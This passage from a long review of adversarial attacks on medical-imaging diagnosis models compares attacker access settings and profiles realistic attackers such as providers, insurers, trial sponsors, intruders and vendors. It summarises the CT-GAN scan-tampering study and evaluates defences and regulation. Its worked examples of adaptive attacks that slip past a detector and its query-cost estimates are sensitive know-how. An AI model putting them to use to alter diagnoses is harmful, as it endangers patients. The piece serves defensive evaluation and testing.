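The label changes to "healthy", by a wider margin than the -0.07 without the defence. A black-box attacker learns nothing by changing pixels by 0.01, but can succeed on the third query with steps of 0.03. Darkening the first pixel lowers the score to 0.10, darkening the second raises it, and brightening the second instead lowers it to -0.05.

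The white-box attacker failed only because FGSM used the zero slopes directly. Computing the slopes without the rounding restores the usual pattern. Finlayson and colleagues note that in 2018 Athalye, Carlini and Wagner quickly broke a series of promising defences that relied on hiding gradients.

At small budgets, the pathology transformer's advantage over ResNet-50 seems real and not just a result of gradient masking. Its gradients were consistently smaller than ResNet-50's, which could have made gradient-based attacks less effective. But the square attack, which doesn't use gradients, also fooled the transformer less often, on 3% of tiles against 24% for ResNet-50. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues also trained ResNet-50 on attacked images, and PGD again fooled it more often than the square attack did at the same budget, at 6.7% against 2.0%.

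### What distorts the comparisons

The attacker in every no-box row above had ample resources. When the target was trained on a medical task, the attacker had the same images or at least images from the same collection. Bortsova and colleagues found that transferred attacks were usually weaker when the surrogate was trained on different patients. No row comes close to strict no-box access, so we can't tell from the table how much weaker an attack would be if the attacker had only 20 scans.

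Changes made with the same budget can also differ in how visible they are. In the pathology study, a doctor who didn't know the attack strengths began to notice the noise at 0.19 when PGD used ResNet-50's gradients, but at 0.13 when it used the transformer's. These thresholds are rough because they come from one observer and three tiles. Comparisons at large budgets may also understate how much access helps, because almost any attack works once it can change the image enough.

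Weak baselines can make a new attack look better than it is. Suya and colleagues showed this on everyday photographs with ODS-RGF, an attack that uses gradients from surrogate models to choose its queries. Its developers had compared it with the square attack, which had no surrogates. ODS-RGF needed 1,242 queries on average and the square attack needed 2,317.

Suya and colleagues then gave the square attack the same four surrogates, trying a transferred image first and sending queries only if it failed. This attack always succeeded and needed 117 queries on average, while ODS-RGF succeeded 97.7% of the time. Having the surrogates therefore helped far more than the new way of using them.

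Tests of attacks that send no queries have a similar problem. Researchers often stop these attacks after a fixed number of steps, which penalizes methods that improve slowly. One targeted attack's success rate rose from below 20% to nearly 80% when it ran for longer, although it had fooled the surrogate model almost immediately. Stopping early can therefore exaggerate how much an attacker loses without the target's gradients.

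For chest X-rays, the choice of task also distorts the results. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Chest X-ray Classification*, Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues reviewed 16 papers published since 2018. Nine tested only a two-class task, nine tested a single architecture, and all 16 used a single image collection. Only five tested an attacker with less than white-box access.

They argue that two-class tests make models look too robust, because a model that scores many findings at once is easier to attack. The evidence they discuss is less clear, because they interpret Ma and colleagues as finding that vulnerability falls as the number of labels increases, whereas Ma and colleagues concluded that it rises. A two-class task can also make attacks seem to transfer less well than they would on tasks with more classes, because it has only one wrong answer.

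Ghamizi and colleagues call for threat models and metrics specific to medical imaging. One X-ray can show several diseases, radiologists disagree about the labels, and confusing two diseases with the same treatment does less harm than missing one that needs a different treatment. The researchers propose a risk measure that reflects these differences in harm, and a score called k-accuracy, which counts how many of the k most probable true findings are among the model's top k.

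Suppose a patient has fluid around the lung and an enlarged heart, and the model ranks these findings highest. An attack that swaps their order changes the top answer, so a test that checks only that answer could count it as a success. With k = 2, the score stays at two after the swap, but drops to one if the attack pushes pneumonia into second place. In tests on three datasets, seven models and 18 diseases, how robust a model appeared depended on the dataset, the architecture and the measure. The reported conclusions could also change when the attacker had only the target's dataset, or no knowledge at all, instead of the model itself.

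## Which settings do deployed diagnosis systems face?

Dong and colleagues claim that black-box and no-box attacks come closest to computer-aided diagnosis in practice, and they call the white-box and gray-box settings "ideal". They cite no evidence for this, and they concede in their introduction that it is hard to imagine how anyone would carry out such attacks on a real diagnosis system. Whether the claim holds depends on the attacker, since a vendor's engineer and a ransomware gang have very different access to the same product. It also depends on where the attacker can change an image, because even an attacker with the weights achieves nothing if the altered image never reaches the model.

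### Between the scanner and the model

A scanner's workstation sends each image to the hospital's picture archiving and communication system (PACS), the central archive from which radiologists retrieve images. The diagnostic model gets a copy. In one English pilot, described in NHS England's *Artificial Intelligence Deployment Platform Pilot*, hospitals send images from their local systems to a shared platform, which forwards each one to an AI product suited to the disease, body part and type of image. The product then returns its interpretation to the platform.

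*CT-GAN* (Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues, 2019) maps where someone could tamper with scans in a typical hospital. An intruder at the archive could change every scan, while one at a radiologist's computer could change only the scans opened there. Some scans also arrive on discs that patients or outside doctors bring in.

An attacker who alters an image before it reaches the archive has to make the change invisible, because the radiologist and the model both receive the altered version. If the attacker alters only the copy sent to the model, the radiologist still reads the original, so the perturbation budget matters much less unless the product sends back a marked-up version of the altered copy.

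### How many queries would a hospital notice?

The NHS performs over 7 million chest X-rays a year, according to the UK government's announcement *AI to speed up cancer diagnosis for millions of NHS patients* (2026). If about 140 hospital trusts shared them equally, each would take about 50,000 a year, or about 137 a day. This rough average gives a scale against which to judge the published black-box attacks.

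The one-pixel attack by Tsai and colleagues needs up to 10,000 queries per image, which is as many chest X-rays as the average trust takes in 73 days. Koga and Takemoto's universal pattern for X-rays would need 1 to 2 million queries, equal to 20 to 40 years of chest X-rays. Even the 500 queries per clip in Dietrich and McShannon's thyroid experiment would equal more than three days of X-rays. An attacker who had to send these queries through the hospital's own system would stand out, and would also have to link each test image to a plausible patient and examination.

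An attacker may not need access to the hospital's system, because a clinic that licenses the same product can query its own copy. If both sites run the same version with the same settings and preprocessing, an image that fools one copy will fool the other, and the hospital will see none of the queries. Black-box attacks on deployed products are therefore most plausible for people who can get legitimate access to the product elsewhere.

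### Six attackers

Dong and colleagues consider financial gain the biggest incentive, and a healthcare provider seeking payment is the obvious case. The provider takes the images, so it does not need to break into a network. Zbrzezny and Grzybowski (2023), in *Deceptive Tricks in Artificial Intelligence*, retell a hypothetical example from Finlayson and colleagues in which an eye doctor puts a universal perturbation on the camera lens. An outside company's software then classifies every photograph as positive, without anyone editing a file. The pattern on the lens would have to work even when out of focus.

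How much a provider can learn about a model it wants to attack depends on who runs the model. If the insurer runs it, the provider finds out only whether the insurer paid the claim, and each attempt is a claim that someone may audit. This is technically black-box access with one crude label per query, but in practice it is close to no-box. A provider that licenses the same model has ordinary black-box access.

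Insurers have the opposite incentive. Zbrzezny and Grzybowski retell another example, in which official guidelines require an insurer to pay for eye surgery when a patient meets set criteria. The insurer can't change the rule, but it could add noise to weakly positive photographs so that fewer patients qualify.

A company sponsoring a clinical trial could alter chest CT scans to all but guarantee a positive result if a model's reading of them decides whether the drug worked, according to AuntMinnie's *Is artificial intelligence vulnerable to cyberattacks?*, which reports the argument of Finlayson and colleagues. The sponsor may know exactly which software will read the scans, and with its own licence it could test altered images for as long as it likes. A sponsor that developed the software has white-box access. The sponsor can't alter the scans if hospitals send them directly to an independent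 laboratory.

Hospital staff see the model's output as part of their work, and some misuse their access to records. LBC's *NHS records more than 3,000 incidents of staff snooping in patient records* reports that 79 English trusts recorded 3,029 cases of staff improperly looking at patient information between 2021/22 and 2025/26. These cases involved viewing records, which is much easier than replacing a scan. An insider who can edit the archive could probably insert a few test images, but not the thousands that most query attacks need.

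An outside intruder may not know which product the hospital uses, and can see its results only by reaching the system that stores them. Without those results, the intruder is a no-box attacker. An intruder who reaches the computer running the model could try to steal the model. Mirsky and colleagues suggest several motives, including making a political candidate appear to have cancer, harming a particular patient, and altering a few scans and then demanding money to reveal which ones.

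Dong and colleagues mention unfair competition as a future motive for attacks. A rival company could buy the product, query it without limit, and use its own expertise to build an excellent surrogate. But the rival would have no access to customers' images, and it could damage the product's reputation more safely by publishing the test results.

The vendor's engineers have the weights. If the product runs on the vendor's servers, the images also pass through them, so an engineer may have everything needed for a white-box attack. The engineer might also be able to change the model or its decision threshold, which would be simpler than altering images. An engineer who leaves with a trained attack generator but no copy of the weights is one of the few natural examples of a gray-box attacker in the generator sense.

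The table gives the likely setting for each attacker. The entries are judgments based on the access each role normally has, since nobody seems to have measured them.

| Attacker | Knowledge of the model | Output seen | Queries without notice | Where they could alter the image | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider, insurer runs the model | Perhaps the product's name | Claim paid or refused | A few | At the camera or before submission | Close to no-box |
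| Provider with its own licence | Product and version | Yes | Thousands, if the software runs locally | At the camera or before submission | Black-box |
| Trial sponsor | Often the exact software | Only with its own licence | Thousands on its own copy, otherwise none | Before the scans go to the reader | Black-box or no-box; white-box if it built the model |
| Hospital insider | Product and version | Yes | Perhaps tens | In the archive, with editing rights | Black-box with few queries |
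| Outside intruder | Little at first | Only if they reach the results | Few | In the archive or on the network | No-box; white-box if they steal the model |
| Competitor | Product, plus expertise in the field | On a purchased copy | Thousands | Nowhere, without help inside a hospital | Black-box |
| Vendor's staff | Everything | Yes | Unlimited | On the vendor's servers, if images go there | White-box; gray-box (generator sense) after leaving |

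Dong and colleagues are right about most of these attackers. However, the people who can query a model the most often can't reach a hospital's images. A competitor, for example, can send plenty of queries but has no access to the images. An intruder may be able to reach the images without being able to query the model. Providers and trial sponsors can have both kinds of access.

### When attackers have the weights

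White-box access is less common but does occur outside the laboratory, most simply when developers publish their model. Mirsky and colleagues tested their altered scans on a lung cancer detector that won a million-dollar competition in 2017 and whose code and trained weights are public. A hospital that used this detector unchanged would give every attacker in the table white-box access. Public backbones and federated learning also expose part of a model or a closely related model.

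Software that runs on a hospital's own computers has to include the weights in some form. The vendor can encrypt them, so that an ordinary user could query the model without limit but not see its weights, which is the setting Suya and colleagues describe. How well the encryption would withstand a skilled administrator depends on the product. If the model runs on the vendor's servers, the hospital never holds the weights, but it has to send its images to those servers.

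The remaining way to get a model's weights is to steal them. In the closest example, which comes from outside medicine, the face-recognition company Clearview AI misconfigured its source-code repository, which let an outside researcher register as a user, according to the *Case Studies Page*, an early collection of attacks on machine-learning systems. Companies may well store trained weights with similar care to source code.

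Stolen weights could remain useful to an attacker for a long time, because the stolen copy matches the hospital's model until that model is updated. Dong and colleagues describe diagnosis systems as unlikely to be updated, though they give this as a reason to doubt that attacks are practical.

### Altered CT scans in a working hospital

Mirsky and colleagues tested whether someone could change scans before a radiologist saw them. With a hospital's permission, they scanned a medical dummy and showed that they could intercept and alter CT scans on the hospital's network. They reported the weaknesses to the hospital's IT staff and the supplier of its archive software.

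CT-GAN adds or removes signs of lung cancer in a CT scan. It cuts a small cube out of the scan, erases the centre, and uses a generator to fill the gap to match the surrounding tissue. The generator that adds cancer was trained on cancerous nodules and the one that removes it on tiny benign ones, all from a public collection of 888 scans.

To see whether the altered scans were convincing, the team gave 80 scans to three radiologists with two, five and seven years of experience, without telling them that some were altered. The lung cancer detector read the same scans. The table shows how many patients each reader misdiagnosed.

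| Scans | Radiologist 1 | Radiologist 2 | Radiologist 3 | Software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 with cancer added | 29 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 30 with cancer removed | 28 | 27 | 26 | 26 |
| 10 with real cancer, unaltered | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 without cancer, unaltered | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

By the paper's count, the software still found cancer in four of the 30 patients whose cancer the team had erased from the scans, although the paper says the alterations fooled the software completely. The radiologists agreed that a third of the added cancers needed immediate surgery or a biopsy, and that all needed some follow-up.

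The team then told the radiologists about the attack and gave them 20 more scans. According to the paper's introduction, the radiologists still misdiagnosed 60% of the patients with added cancers and 87% of those with removed ones. The results section gives 70% and 90%, which is what you get if you count the software as a fourth reader that was wrong every time. These percentages are very rough because there were only five scans of each kind. The warning also made the radiologists suspicious of genuine scans.

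When the team tried a cruder forgery, pasting ready-made cancers into ten healthy scans, one of the radiologists identified all ten as fake but also rejected three of ten genuine scans.

The hospital test and the reading test were separate, so no radiologist made a diagnosis from a scan that the team had altered in the hospital's network. Together, the two tests are still strong evidence that an intruder could cause a wrong diagnosis.

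CT-GAN is less informative about adversarial examples, because it changes the medical content of the scan, which a small perturbation does not. It is a no-box attack, since its generators need neither the detector's weights nor its outputs. An intruder who can already replace scans and wants a wrong diagnosis would probably prefer CT-GAN, because it fools the radiologist as well as the software.

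### Is the threat realistic?

There are much simpler ways to commit fraud than attacking a diagnostic model. A dishonest provider can bill for a scan that never happened, send in another patient's image, or now generate a fake one. The Straits Times' *Fake X-rays created by AI fool radiologists* describes a study in which 17 radiologists looked at 264 X-rays, half of them made by ChatGPT or RoentGen, an X-ray generator. Only 41% of the radiologists noticed the generated images unprompted. Once they knew some were generated, they told real from fake with 75% accuracy. Someone can therefore generate an X-ray to support a false claim for a broken bone without knowing anything about a diagnostic model.

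The reply is that a small perturbation is easier to deny. Zbrzezny and Grzybowski summarize the argument of Finlayson and colleagues that experts often disagree about borderline images, so if someone pushes a borderline case over the threshold, it is hard to show that anything improper happened. The image comes from the right patient and shows the right anatomy. I find this convincing for borderline cases where software decides, such as automated checks of insurance claims. But deniability doesn't help a provider who wants payment for treating a plainly healthy eye.

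A second objection is that clinicians review the results. The chest X-ray software in half of England's NHS trusts acts as a "second pair of eyes" for radiologists, and the government plans to extend it to every trust by 2029. If an attack makes the software miss a tumour that the radiologist can still see, the patient loses a safeguard but may still get the right diagnosis.

That protection depends on how many people read each image and how carefully. Two specialists read each mammogram in the English screening programme. EDITH, a trial expected to include nearly 700,000 women at 30 sites, is testing whether one specialist with AI support is enough for most of them, according to unwire.hk's *英啟動全球最大 AI 乳癌普查試驗 測試多數影像改由一名專科覆核* (2026). A specialist still sees every image, and NHS staff make every clinical decision. In one arm of the trial, the software grades the image before the specialist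 reads it. Fewer than 1% of women screened have cancer, so a low grade will almost always be right and the specialist would have good reason to trust it. An attack that produced a false low grade could therefore affect the specialist's reading too. In the other arm, the software checks the image after the specialist, so the same attack would only remove a second chance to catch a cancer the specialist had missed.

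None of the attack experiments described so far measured how often a manipulated result changes a clinician's decision. Until someone measures this, the success rate against the model is an upper limit on the harm in any workflow where a person reads the same image independently.

The attacker also has to reach the image, and an outsider who can rewrite a hospital's archive has little need for an adversarial attack, because locking the files and demanding a ransom is a proven way to make money. US healthcare organizations suffered 460 ransomware attacks and 182 data breaches in 2025, according to FBI figures in Healthcare in Europe's *Radiology vs. ransomware* (2026). This objection is weaker for providers and trial sponsors, who handle the images legitimately. The most realistic attacker is probably someone who supplies the image and profits from the model's decision, in a process where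 nobody else examines the image closely.

### The record of real attacks

A short search of news and official sources up to late 2026 found no confirmed adversarial attack on a diagnostic model in clinical use. It didn't cover the records of the FDA, the US cybersecurity agency CISA or the US health department, so it can't rule one out.

Po-Hao Chen, who chairs the security committee of the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine, told Healthcare in Europe that no published data exist on successful attacks against radiology departments specifically. He also said that such attacks have increased exponentially since 2000, which is difficult to check without data. The OECD's public monitor of AI incidents has an entry on language models in radiology, *LLM Cybersecurity Risks in Healthcare Spotlighted* (2025), which is classified as a hazard because no harm had occurred. Its entry on fake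 X-rays, *AI-Generated Deepfake X-Rays Deceive Radiologists and AI Systems* (2026), is about a research study.

One website, AI Security Wire, claims a real case. Its *Incident Report* describes an attack on chest X-ray software at an NHS trust in the East of England, which it says was confirmed in May 2026. It says someone added a universal perturbation of at most 4/255 to between 340 and 400 images over about six weeks to make the software miss disease. The report doesn't name the trust, the vendor or its own author, and it links to no evidence. Follow-up searches found no confirmation from the NHS, the UK's medical device or data protection regulators, or the press.

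Parts of the account are also odd. It says the pattern was meant to produce confident negative results, but the vendor noticed the attack because of an unusual number of middling scores. The pattern may have been poorly made, or the story may have been invented. Without a second source, the report shouldn't count as evidence that such an attack has happened.

The lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that nobody has tried, because an altered image would be harder to notice than ransomware. When criminals attacked Synnovis, a laboratory company serving the NHS, in 2024, hospitals cancelled thousands of appointments and operations, and the gang published over 400 gigabytes of stolen data. Even so, the company took nearly 18 months to complete its investigation, according to Computer Weekly's *Scale of Synnovis breach widens as Essex NHS Trust comes forward*. A slightly altered X-ray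 would cause no disruption, and a hospital could easily put the wrong result down to an ordinary software error.

Attackers have already made money by attacking image recognition outside medicine. MITRE, a research organization that collects reports of attacks on AI systems, cites losses of over $77 million from an adversarial attack on a foreign tax authority's face recognition system. People who log in with their face supply the image themselves, much as a provider does when it sends a scan to an insurer.

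## What do the settings mean for testing and defence?

A developer who expects only no-box attackers should still test the model against white-box attacks. The best attack can't get stronger when the attacker has less access, so the model's accuracy under the best white-box attack is a lower bound on its accuracy in the other settings, provided the attacker's goal and perturbation budget stay the same.

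Secrecy can also fail during a product's years of use. An engineer may leave with a copy of the weights, or an intruder may steal them. FDA's guidance for manufacturers, *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), similarly warns that if a tester can exploit a software flaw before release, attackers will probably find it easier to exploit as the product ages. FDA also considers it impossible to estimate the likelihood of an attack from past incidents, and suggests that manufacturers either assume the worst case or justify a milder assumption. This advice fits diagnostic models because there are no confirmed attacks on them to count.

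White-box tests take little computing time. When Dong and colleagues timed attacks on a ResNet-18 classifier, AutoAttack took about 12 minutes on retinal photographs and 24 on skin images, while the square attack took 9 and 29 minutes. PGD took less than a minute on either, but it can miss errors that other attacks find. At a budget of 1/255, PGD cut the two-class retinal model's accuracy from 71.3% to 21.3%, while the square attack cut it to 13.3% without using any gradients.

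Nearly every ordinary model fails white-box tests, so a developer learns little from them about a model's exposure to a particular attacker. To assess that, the developer also has to test with less access to the model. Bortsova and colleagues recommend simulating several attack scenarios, using surrogate models that differ from the target in various ways.

### Attacks that take the defence into account

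A white-box test of a protected model has to include the defence. Suppose a hospital gives the three-pixel model a detector that rejects any image in which neighbouring pixels differ by more than 0.15. The patient's image, (0.5, 0.4, 0.3), passes. The detector rejects the usual attack image, (0.47, 0.43, 0.27), because its last two pixels differ by 0.16.

An attacker who knows the rule darkens the third pixel by 0.02 instead of 0.03. The image is now (0.47, 0.43, 0.28), the jump is exactly 0.15, and the score is

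2(0.47) - 3(0.43) + 4(0.28) - 0.8 = -0.03

In this adaptive attack, the detector accepts the image and the model labels it "healthy". A test that used only the standard attack would have given the detector a perfect result.

Published detectors look for subtler signs, such as unusual values in a network's last layers, but they have the same weakness. Bortsova and colleagues conclude from earlier research that almost all proposed defences stop only some attacks, barely work against very small changes, or fail easily once the attacker knows about them. Detectors also raise false alarms. If one wrongly flagged 1% of genuine images, an average English trust, which takes 50,000 chest X-rays a year, would have to check about 500 flagged images, probably without finding an attack.

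Some defences clean the image before diagnosis. MedRDF, for example, makes many copies of an image with random noise added, uses a separate network to remove the noise from each copy, and takes a majority vote on the diagnosis. A hospital can add it to an existing model without retraining. But Dong and colleagues warn that the informative part of a medical image may be only a few pixels, which such processing can erase. An adaptive attacker would include the cleaning step when computing gradients, or average over many runs if the step is random. If these gradients are hard to compute, the defence may only be masking them.

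Many medical studies of defences don't include an adaptive attack. Dong and colleagues describe one such study, on outlining brain tumours, in which defensive distillation withstood single-step FGSM attacks better than adversarial training did. Carlini and Wagner had already defeated defensive distillation on everyday images with the attack now named after them.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training doesn't depend on the attacker's ignorance. The developer trains the model on attacked images, looking for weights θ that solve

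min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over |δᵢ| ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

The inner maximum is the attacker's search for the highest loss within the budget. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the worst-case images this search finds. No formula gives the inner maximum for a deep network, so the training program typically runs PGD on each batch of images, updates the weights, and then repeats the attack on the updated model with the next batch.

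In the three-pixel model, the inner maximum can be computed exactly. With ε = 0.03, the worst change takes the diseased patient's score from 0.20 to -0.07 and the loss from 0.598 to 0.729. A second model, with weights (1, -1, 2) and a bias of -0.55, gives the unaltered image a score of 0.15 and a loss of 0.621, so ordinary training on this patient would favour the first model. But the worst change lowers the second model's score by only 0.03 × (1 + 1 + 2) = 0.12, which leaves it positive at 0.03, with a loss of 0.678. Adversarial training would therefore favour the second model, which gives the unaltered image a lower score but keeps the right label under attack.

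Dong and colleagues compared five versions of adversarial training on medical images. PGD-AT is the standard version described above, and MPAdvT is a version for diagnostic models. The table gives ResNet-18's accuracy on two-class tasks. "Attacked" means under a white-box AutoAttack with a budget of 8/255, apparently on the 0–1 scale.

| Training | Retina, clean | Retina, attacked | Skin, clean | Skin, attacked |
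|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 71.3% | 0.0% | 64.9% | 1.6% |
| PGD-AT | 58.8% | 42.1% | 61.2% | 34.8% |
| TRADES | 62.1% | 25.4% | 62.3% | 18.9% |
| MART | 55.0% | 49.2% | 61.1% | 32.3% |
| MPAdvT | 59.5% | 42.7% | 61.2% | 35.7% |
| HAT | 62.5% | 20.0% | 68.6% | 22.3% |

They call the loss of accuracy on clean images slight, but on the retinal task it was 9 to 16 percentage points. That is 21 to 39 more wrong answers on what appears to be a test set of 240 photographs.

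MART seems the most robust on retinal images, but its 55.0% accuracy on clean images makes this hard to interpret. A model that gave every image the more common label would get at least half of them right, and it would score as very robust on the benchmark because no attack could change its answers. Reporting AUC alongside accuracy would have shown whether MART was close to behaving this way.

Whether the protection is worth using depends on how common attacks are. With PGD-AT, the retinal model loses 12.5 points on clean images and gains 42.1 on attacked ones. It therefore makes fewer errors overall only if attackers alter more than about 23% of the images (12.5/(12.5 + 42.1)). No hospital faces nearly that many attacks. But this calculation counts all errors equally, and one deliberately hidden cancer could matter more than several accidental misgradings.

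The trade-off was much better in other tests. With a larger network, Wide-ResNet-28-10, HAT reduced clean accuracy on four retinal grades from 63.7% to 61.2% and raised accuracy under AutoAttack from zero to 43.9%. At those rates, HAT is justified if at least about 5% of images are attacked. On the same task with ResNet-18, HAT left only 1.7% accuracy under attack, so a result for one network is weak evidence about another.

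Adversarial training barely reduced the accuracy of networks that outline structures. On clean images, the Dice score of the U-Net that outlines lungs on X-rays fell from 0.988 to 0.981. Under a PGD attack on the Dice score, adversarial training raised the network's score from 0.246 to 0.860.

For chest X-rays with 14 findings, adversarial training with a budget of 4/255 even raised the AUC on clean images, from 0.710 to 0.736. Dong and colleagues suggest that small changes act like extra training images, because X-rays share so much of their anatomy. Under PGD at 1/255, the defence raised the AUC from 0.233 to 0.659, but at 8/255 the defended model's AUC was 0.304, much worse than guessing.

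Robustness may not carry over well to new hospitals either. The team also trained CLIP models, which match images with text, on attacked X-rays from one collection and tested them on three others. The best AUC under attack was 0.694 on one collection, 0.541 on another and 0.505, about chance level, on PadChest. The team nevertheless reports that the robustness generalized effectively.

### Is it worth protecting against weaker attackers?

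The benchmark includes black-box and no-box attacks on the same models. On the two-class retinal task, the black-box square attack at 8/255 reduced accuracy to 0% for the ordinary model and 43.8% for the PGD-AT model. The no-box attack, which used PGD images made on a MobileNetV2 surrogate, reduced accuracy to 10.4% and 55.8%, respectively. The PGD-AT model lost only 3 points to the no-box attack, but a no-box attacker who expected the defence could train the surrogate on attacked images too. Dong and colleagues don't report such a test.

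Adversarial training can also leave a model less accurate under weak attacks than ordinary training does. On the three-class skin task, no-box attacks at 1/255 left the ordinary model 57% to 59% accurate, while the PGD-AT model was about 52% accurate with or without them. At 2/255 the two models were about equal, and the defence clearly helped only at larger perturbations. A developer who was sure that the weights and outputs would stay secret might reasonably leave this model unprotected, but few developers can be that sure.

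Dong and colleagues say that adversarial training can take dozens of times as long as ordinary training, but in their own measurements it took 3 to 4 times as long for the classifiers and about 11 times as long for the U-Nets. For the skin-lesion U-Net, 100 passes through the training data would take about four hours instead of 23 minutes on one graphics processor. For a company with a medical product, the extra errors on ordinary patients are likely to be a bigger obstacle than the computing time.

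### Limiting what a black-box attacker can learn

Query limits, coarser outputs and monitoring work by withholding information from an attacker who has to query the model. An average English trust takes about 137 chest X-rays a day, so a limit of 200 images a day would rarely affect it. Under that limit, the one-pixel attack would need up to 50 days for one patient's image and the thyroid attack would need three days for one clip, but the attack on ultrasound settings would fit within one day's limit. A limit helps most against attacks that search over many pixels, and it has to be high enough that a busy emergency department doesn't lose access to its software partway through the day.

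Coarser outputs also force attackers to make more queries. In the experiment by Ilyas and colleagues, showing the attacker only the label increased the number of queries more than 200-fold. But clinicians who see only the label can't tell a finding at 51% from one at 99%, which may affect how soon they look at the image. Showing a few bands, such as low, medium and high, would keep some of that information, though an attacker could still use an image close to the edge of a band to learn which small changes matter.

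Query attacks tend to involve many versions of the same image, so monitoring software could flag them by comparing each image with recent ones. A hospital may send an X-ray twice by mistake, but it has no ordinary reason to send 500 copies with slightly different pixels. An attacker could respond by spreading queries over several accounts or by training a substitute model on varied images. If the diagnostic model runs on a dishonest clinic's own computer, the vendor may never see the queries.

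None of these measures affects a no-box attacker.

### Withholding data and design

Developers can try to defend against no-box attacks by making good surrogates harder to build. Private training data and an unusual architecture both reduced transfer in most of the experiments by Bortsova and colleagues. They advise developers of security-critical systems not to rely only on standard components, such as pretrained architectures and public datasets, and not to disclose design specifications. They recommend these measures in addition to other defences.

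The advice helps against an outsider with a public X-ray archive but has little effect on an attacker who steals the weights. Giving up public pretraining can also make diagnoses much less accurate, as it did with the small retinal model. Fewer outsiders use an unusual architecture, so its faults are less likely to be found. If the training data is private, a hospital will find it harder to check whether the model learned from patients like its own.

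Relying on secrecy also goes against Kerckhoffs's principle, a long-standing rule from cryptography that a system should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. The weights are the closest thing a diagnostic model has to a key. A bank can change a key in seconds, but a developer whose weights leak has to retrain the model and validate it again, and attacks built against the old version may still transfer to the new one.

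Hospitals need some design details to protect themselves. If researchers publish a universal perturbation for a pathology backbone, only a hospital that knows its software uses that backbone can ask for an update or take extra care with outside slides. FDA makes the same argument about ordinary software, warning that undisclosed third-party components can hide sources of risk. It asks manufacturers to give users a software bill of materials, a machine-readable list of the components in a product. It is less clear whether a backbone's trained weights belong on that list, but the reasoning applies equally to them.

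Bortsova and colleagues exempt evaluation methods and data from their advice, which removes much of the conflict. Other researchers can judge a robustness claim if they know the attacks, budgets and test images, even without the full design. Developers can share the remaining details with regulators, independent testers and customers without publishing them. The FDA allows manufacturers to restrict some security information to users, for instance through an online portal. A dishonest customer would still see that information, so developers shouldn't count secrecy towards a model's measured robustness.

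The table summarizes which attackers each measure hinders and what clinicians give up.

| Measure | Works mainly against | Cost to clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | All settings, within the training budget | Often more errors on ordinary images |
| Detector or cleaning step | Attackers who don't know about it | False alarms, or lost detail |
| Query limit | Black-box | Delays on busy days |
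| Coarser outputs | Black-box | Less help with borderline cases |
| Query monitoring | Black-box | Occasional blocked images |
| Private training data | No-box | Harder to judge whether the model suits their patients |
| Unusual architecture, no public pretraining | No-box; gray-box, partial knowledge | Sometimes much lower accuracy |
| Regular retraining | Gray-box, generator sense | Results that change between versions |
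| Less disclosure | No-box; gray-box, partial knowledge | Less warning of known weaknesses |

### What regulators ask for

FDA issued the current version of its cybersecurity guidance on 3 February 2026. According to *FDA reissues cybersecurity guidance to align with QMSR* (Al-Faruque, 2026), it replaced references to the old quality-system rules with references to the new ones. The guidance is not binding, but US law requires makers of devices that can connect to the internet to submit a software bill of materials and a plan for handling vulnerabilities.

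The guidance covers devices that contain AI. It recommends a threat model that states its assumptions, such as that an adversary controls the hospital network and can alter, drop or replay data. Such an attacker could change an image on its way to the model, but the example doesn't specify what the attacker knows about the model. The recommended tests include malformed inputs, penetration testing and "closed box" scans, which look for known software vulnerabilities and are different from black-box attacks on a model. The testing section doesn't recommend white-box, black-box or no-box attacks on a diagnostic model.

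FDA released a draft of its separate guidance on AI-enabled devices in January 2025 (Al-Faruque, 2025, *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices*). The draft lists model evasion among the threats to AI but doesn't specify the attacker's access. FDA has put the final version on its B-list, its second tier of planned guidance. The agency also published a discussion paper on generative AI devices in August 2026, but it sets no regulatory expectations (National Law Review, 2026, *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*).

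The European Union is more explicit. Article 15 of its AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It lists adversarial examples, or "model evasion", among the attacks that developers must address where appropriate. Medical software counts as high-risk if it needs an independent conformity assessment, as most diagnostic imaging software does. Article 15 doesn't specify an attack setting or a perturbation budget either. It also refers to attacks by "unauthorised third parties", which may not include a clinic that submits altered images to software it is licensed to use.

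These duties don't apply yet. An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date applies to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, and the original Act includes medical devices in that group.

### What a robustness report should state

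Since none of these rules fixes a setting, two manufacturers could both report that they had tested against adversarial examples and mean very different things. A hospital could compare their reports if each one stated:

- **Access:** whether the attacker had the weights, part of the design, outputs or none of these, and at what stage. For black-box tests, the report should give the number of queries and the detail of the outputs. For no-box tests, it should give the surrogate's architecture, starting weights and training data, and how far that data overlaps with the target's.
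- **Goal:** which wrong answer the attacker wanted, with missed disease and false alarms counted separately.
- **Change:** the perturbation budget with its pixel scale, whether the change survived saving and preprocessing, and who judged whether it was visible.
- **Attacks:** the methods, step counts and random starts, and whether the testers adapted them to every defence in the product.
- **Results:** accuracy and AUC on the same images before and after the attack, the number of images, the effect of random noise of the same size, and the accuracy of always giving the commonest answer.
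- **Version:** the model, preprocessing and decision threshold tested, and which updates would require a new test.
- **Testers:** their expertise, their independence from the developers and how long they spent, which FDA already asks for in reports on penetration tests.
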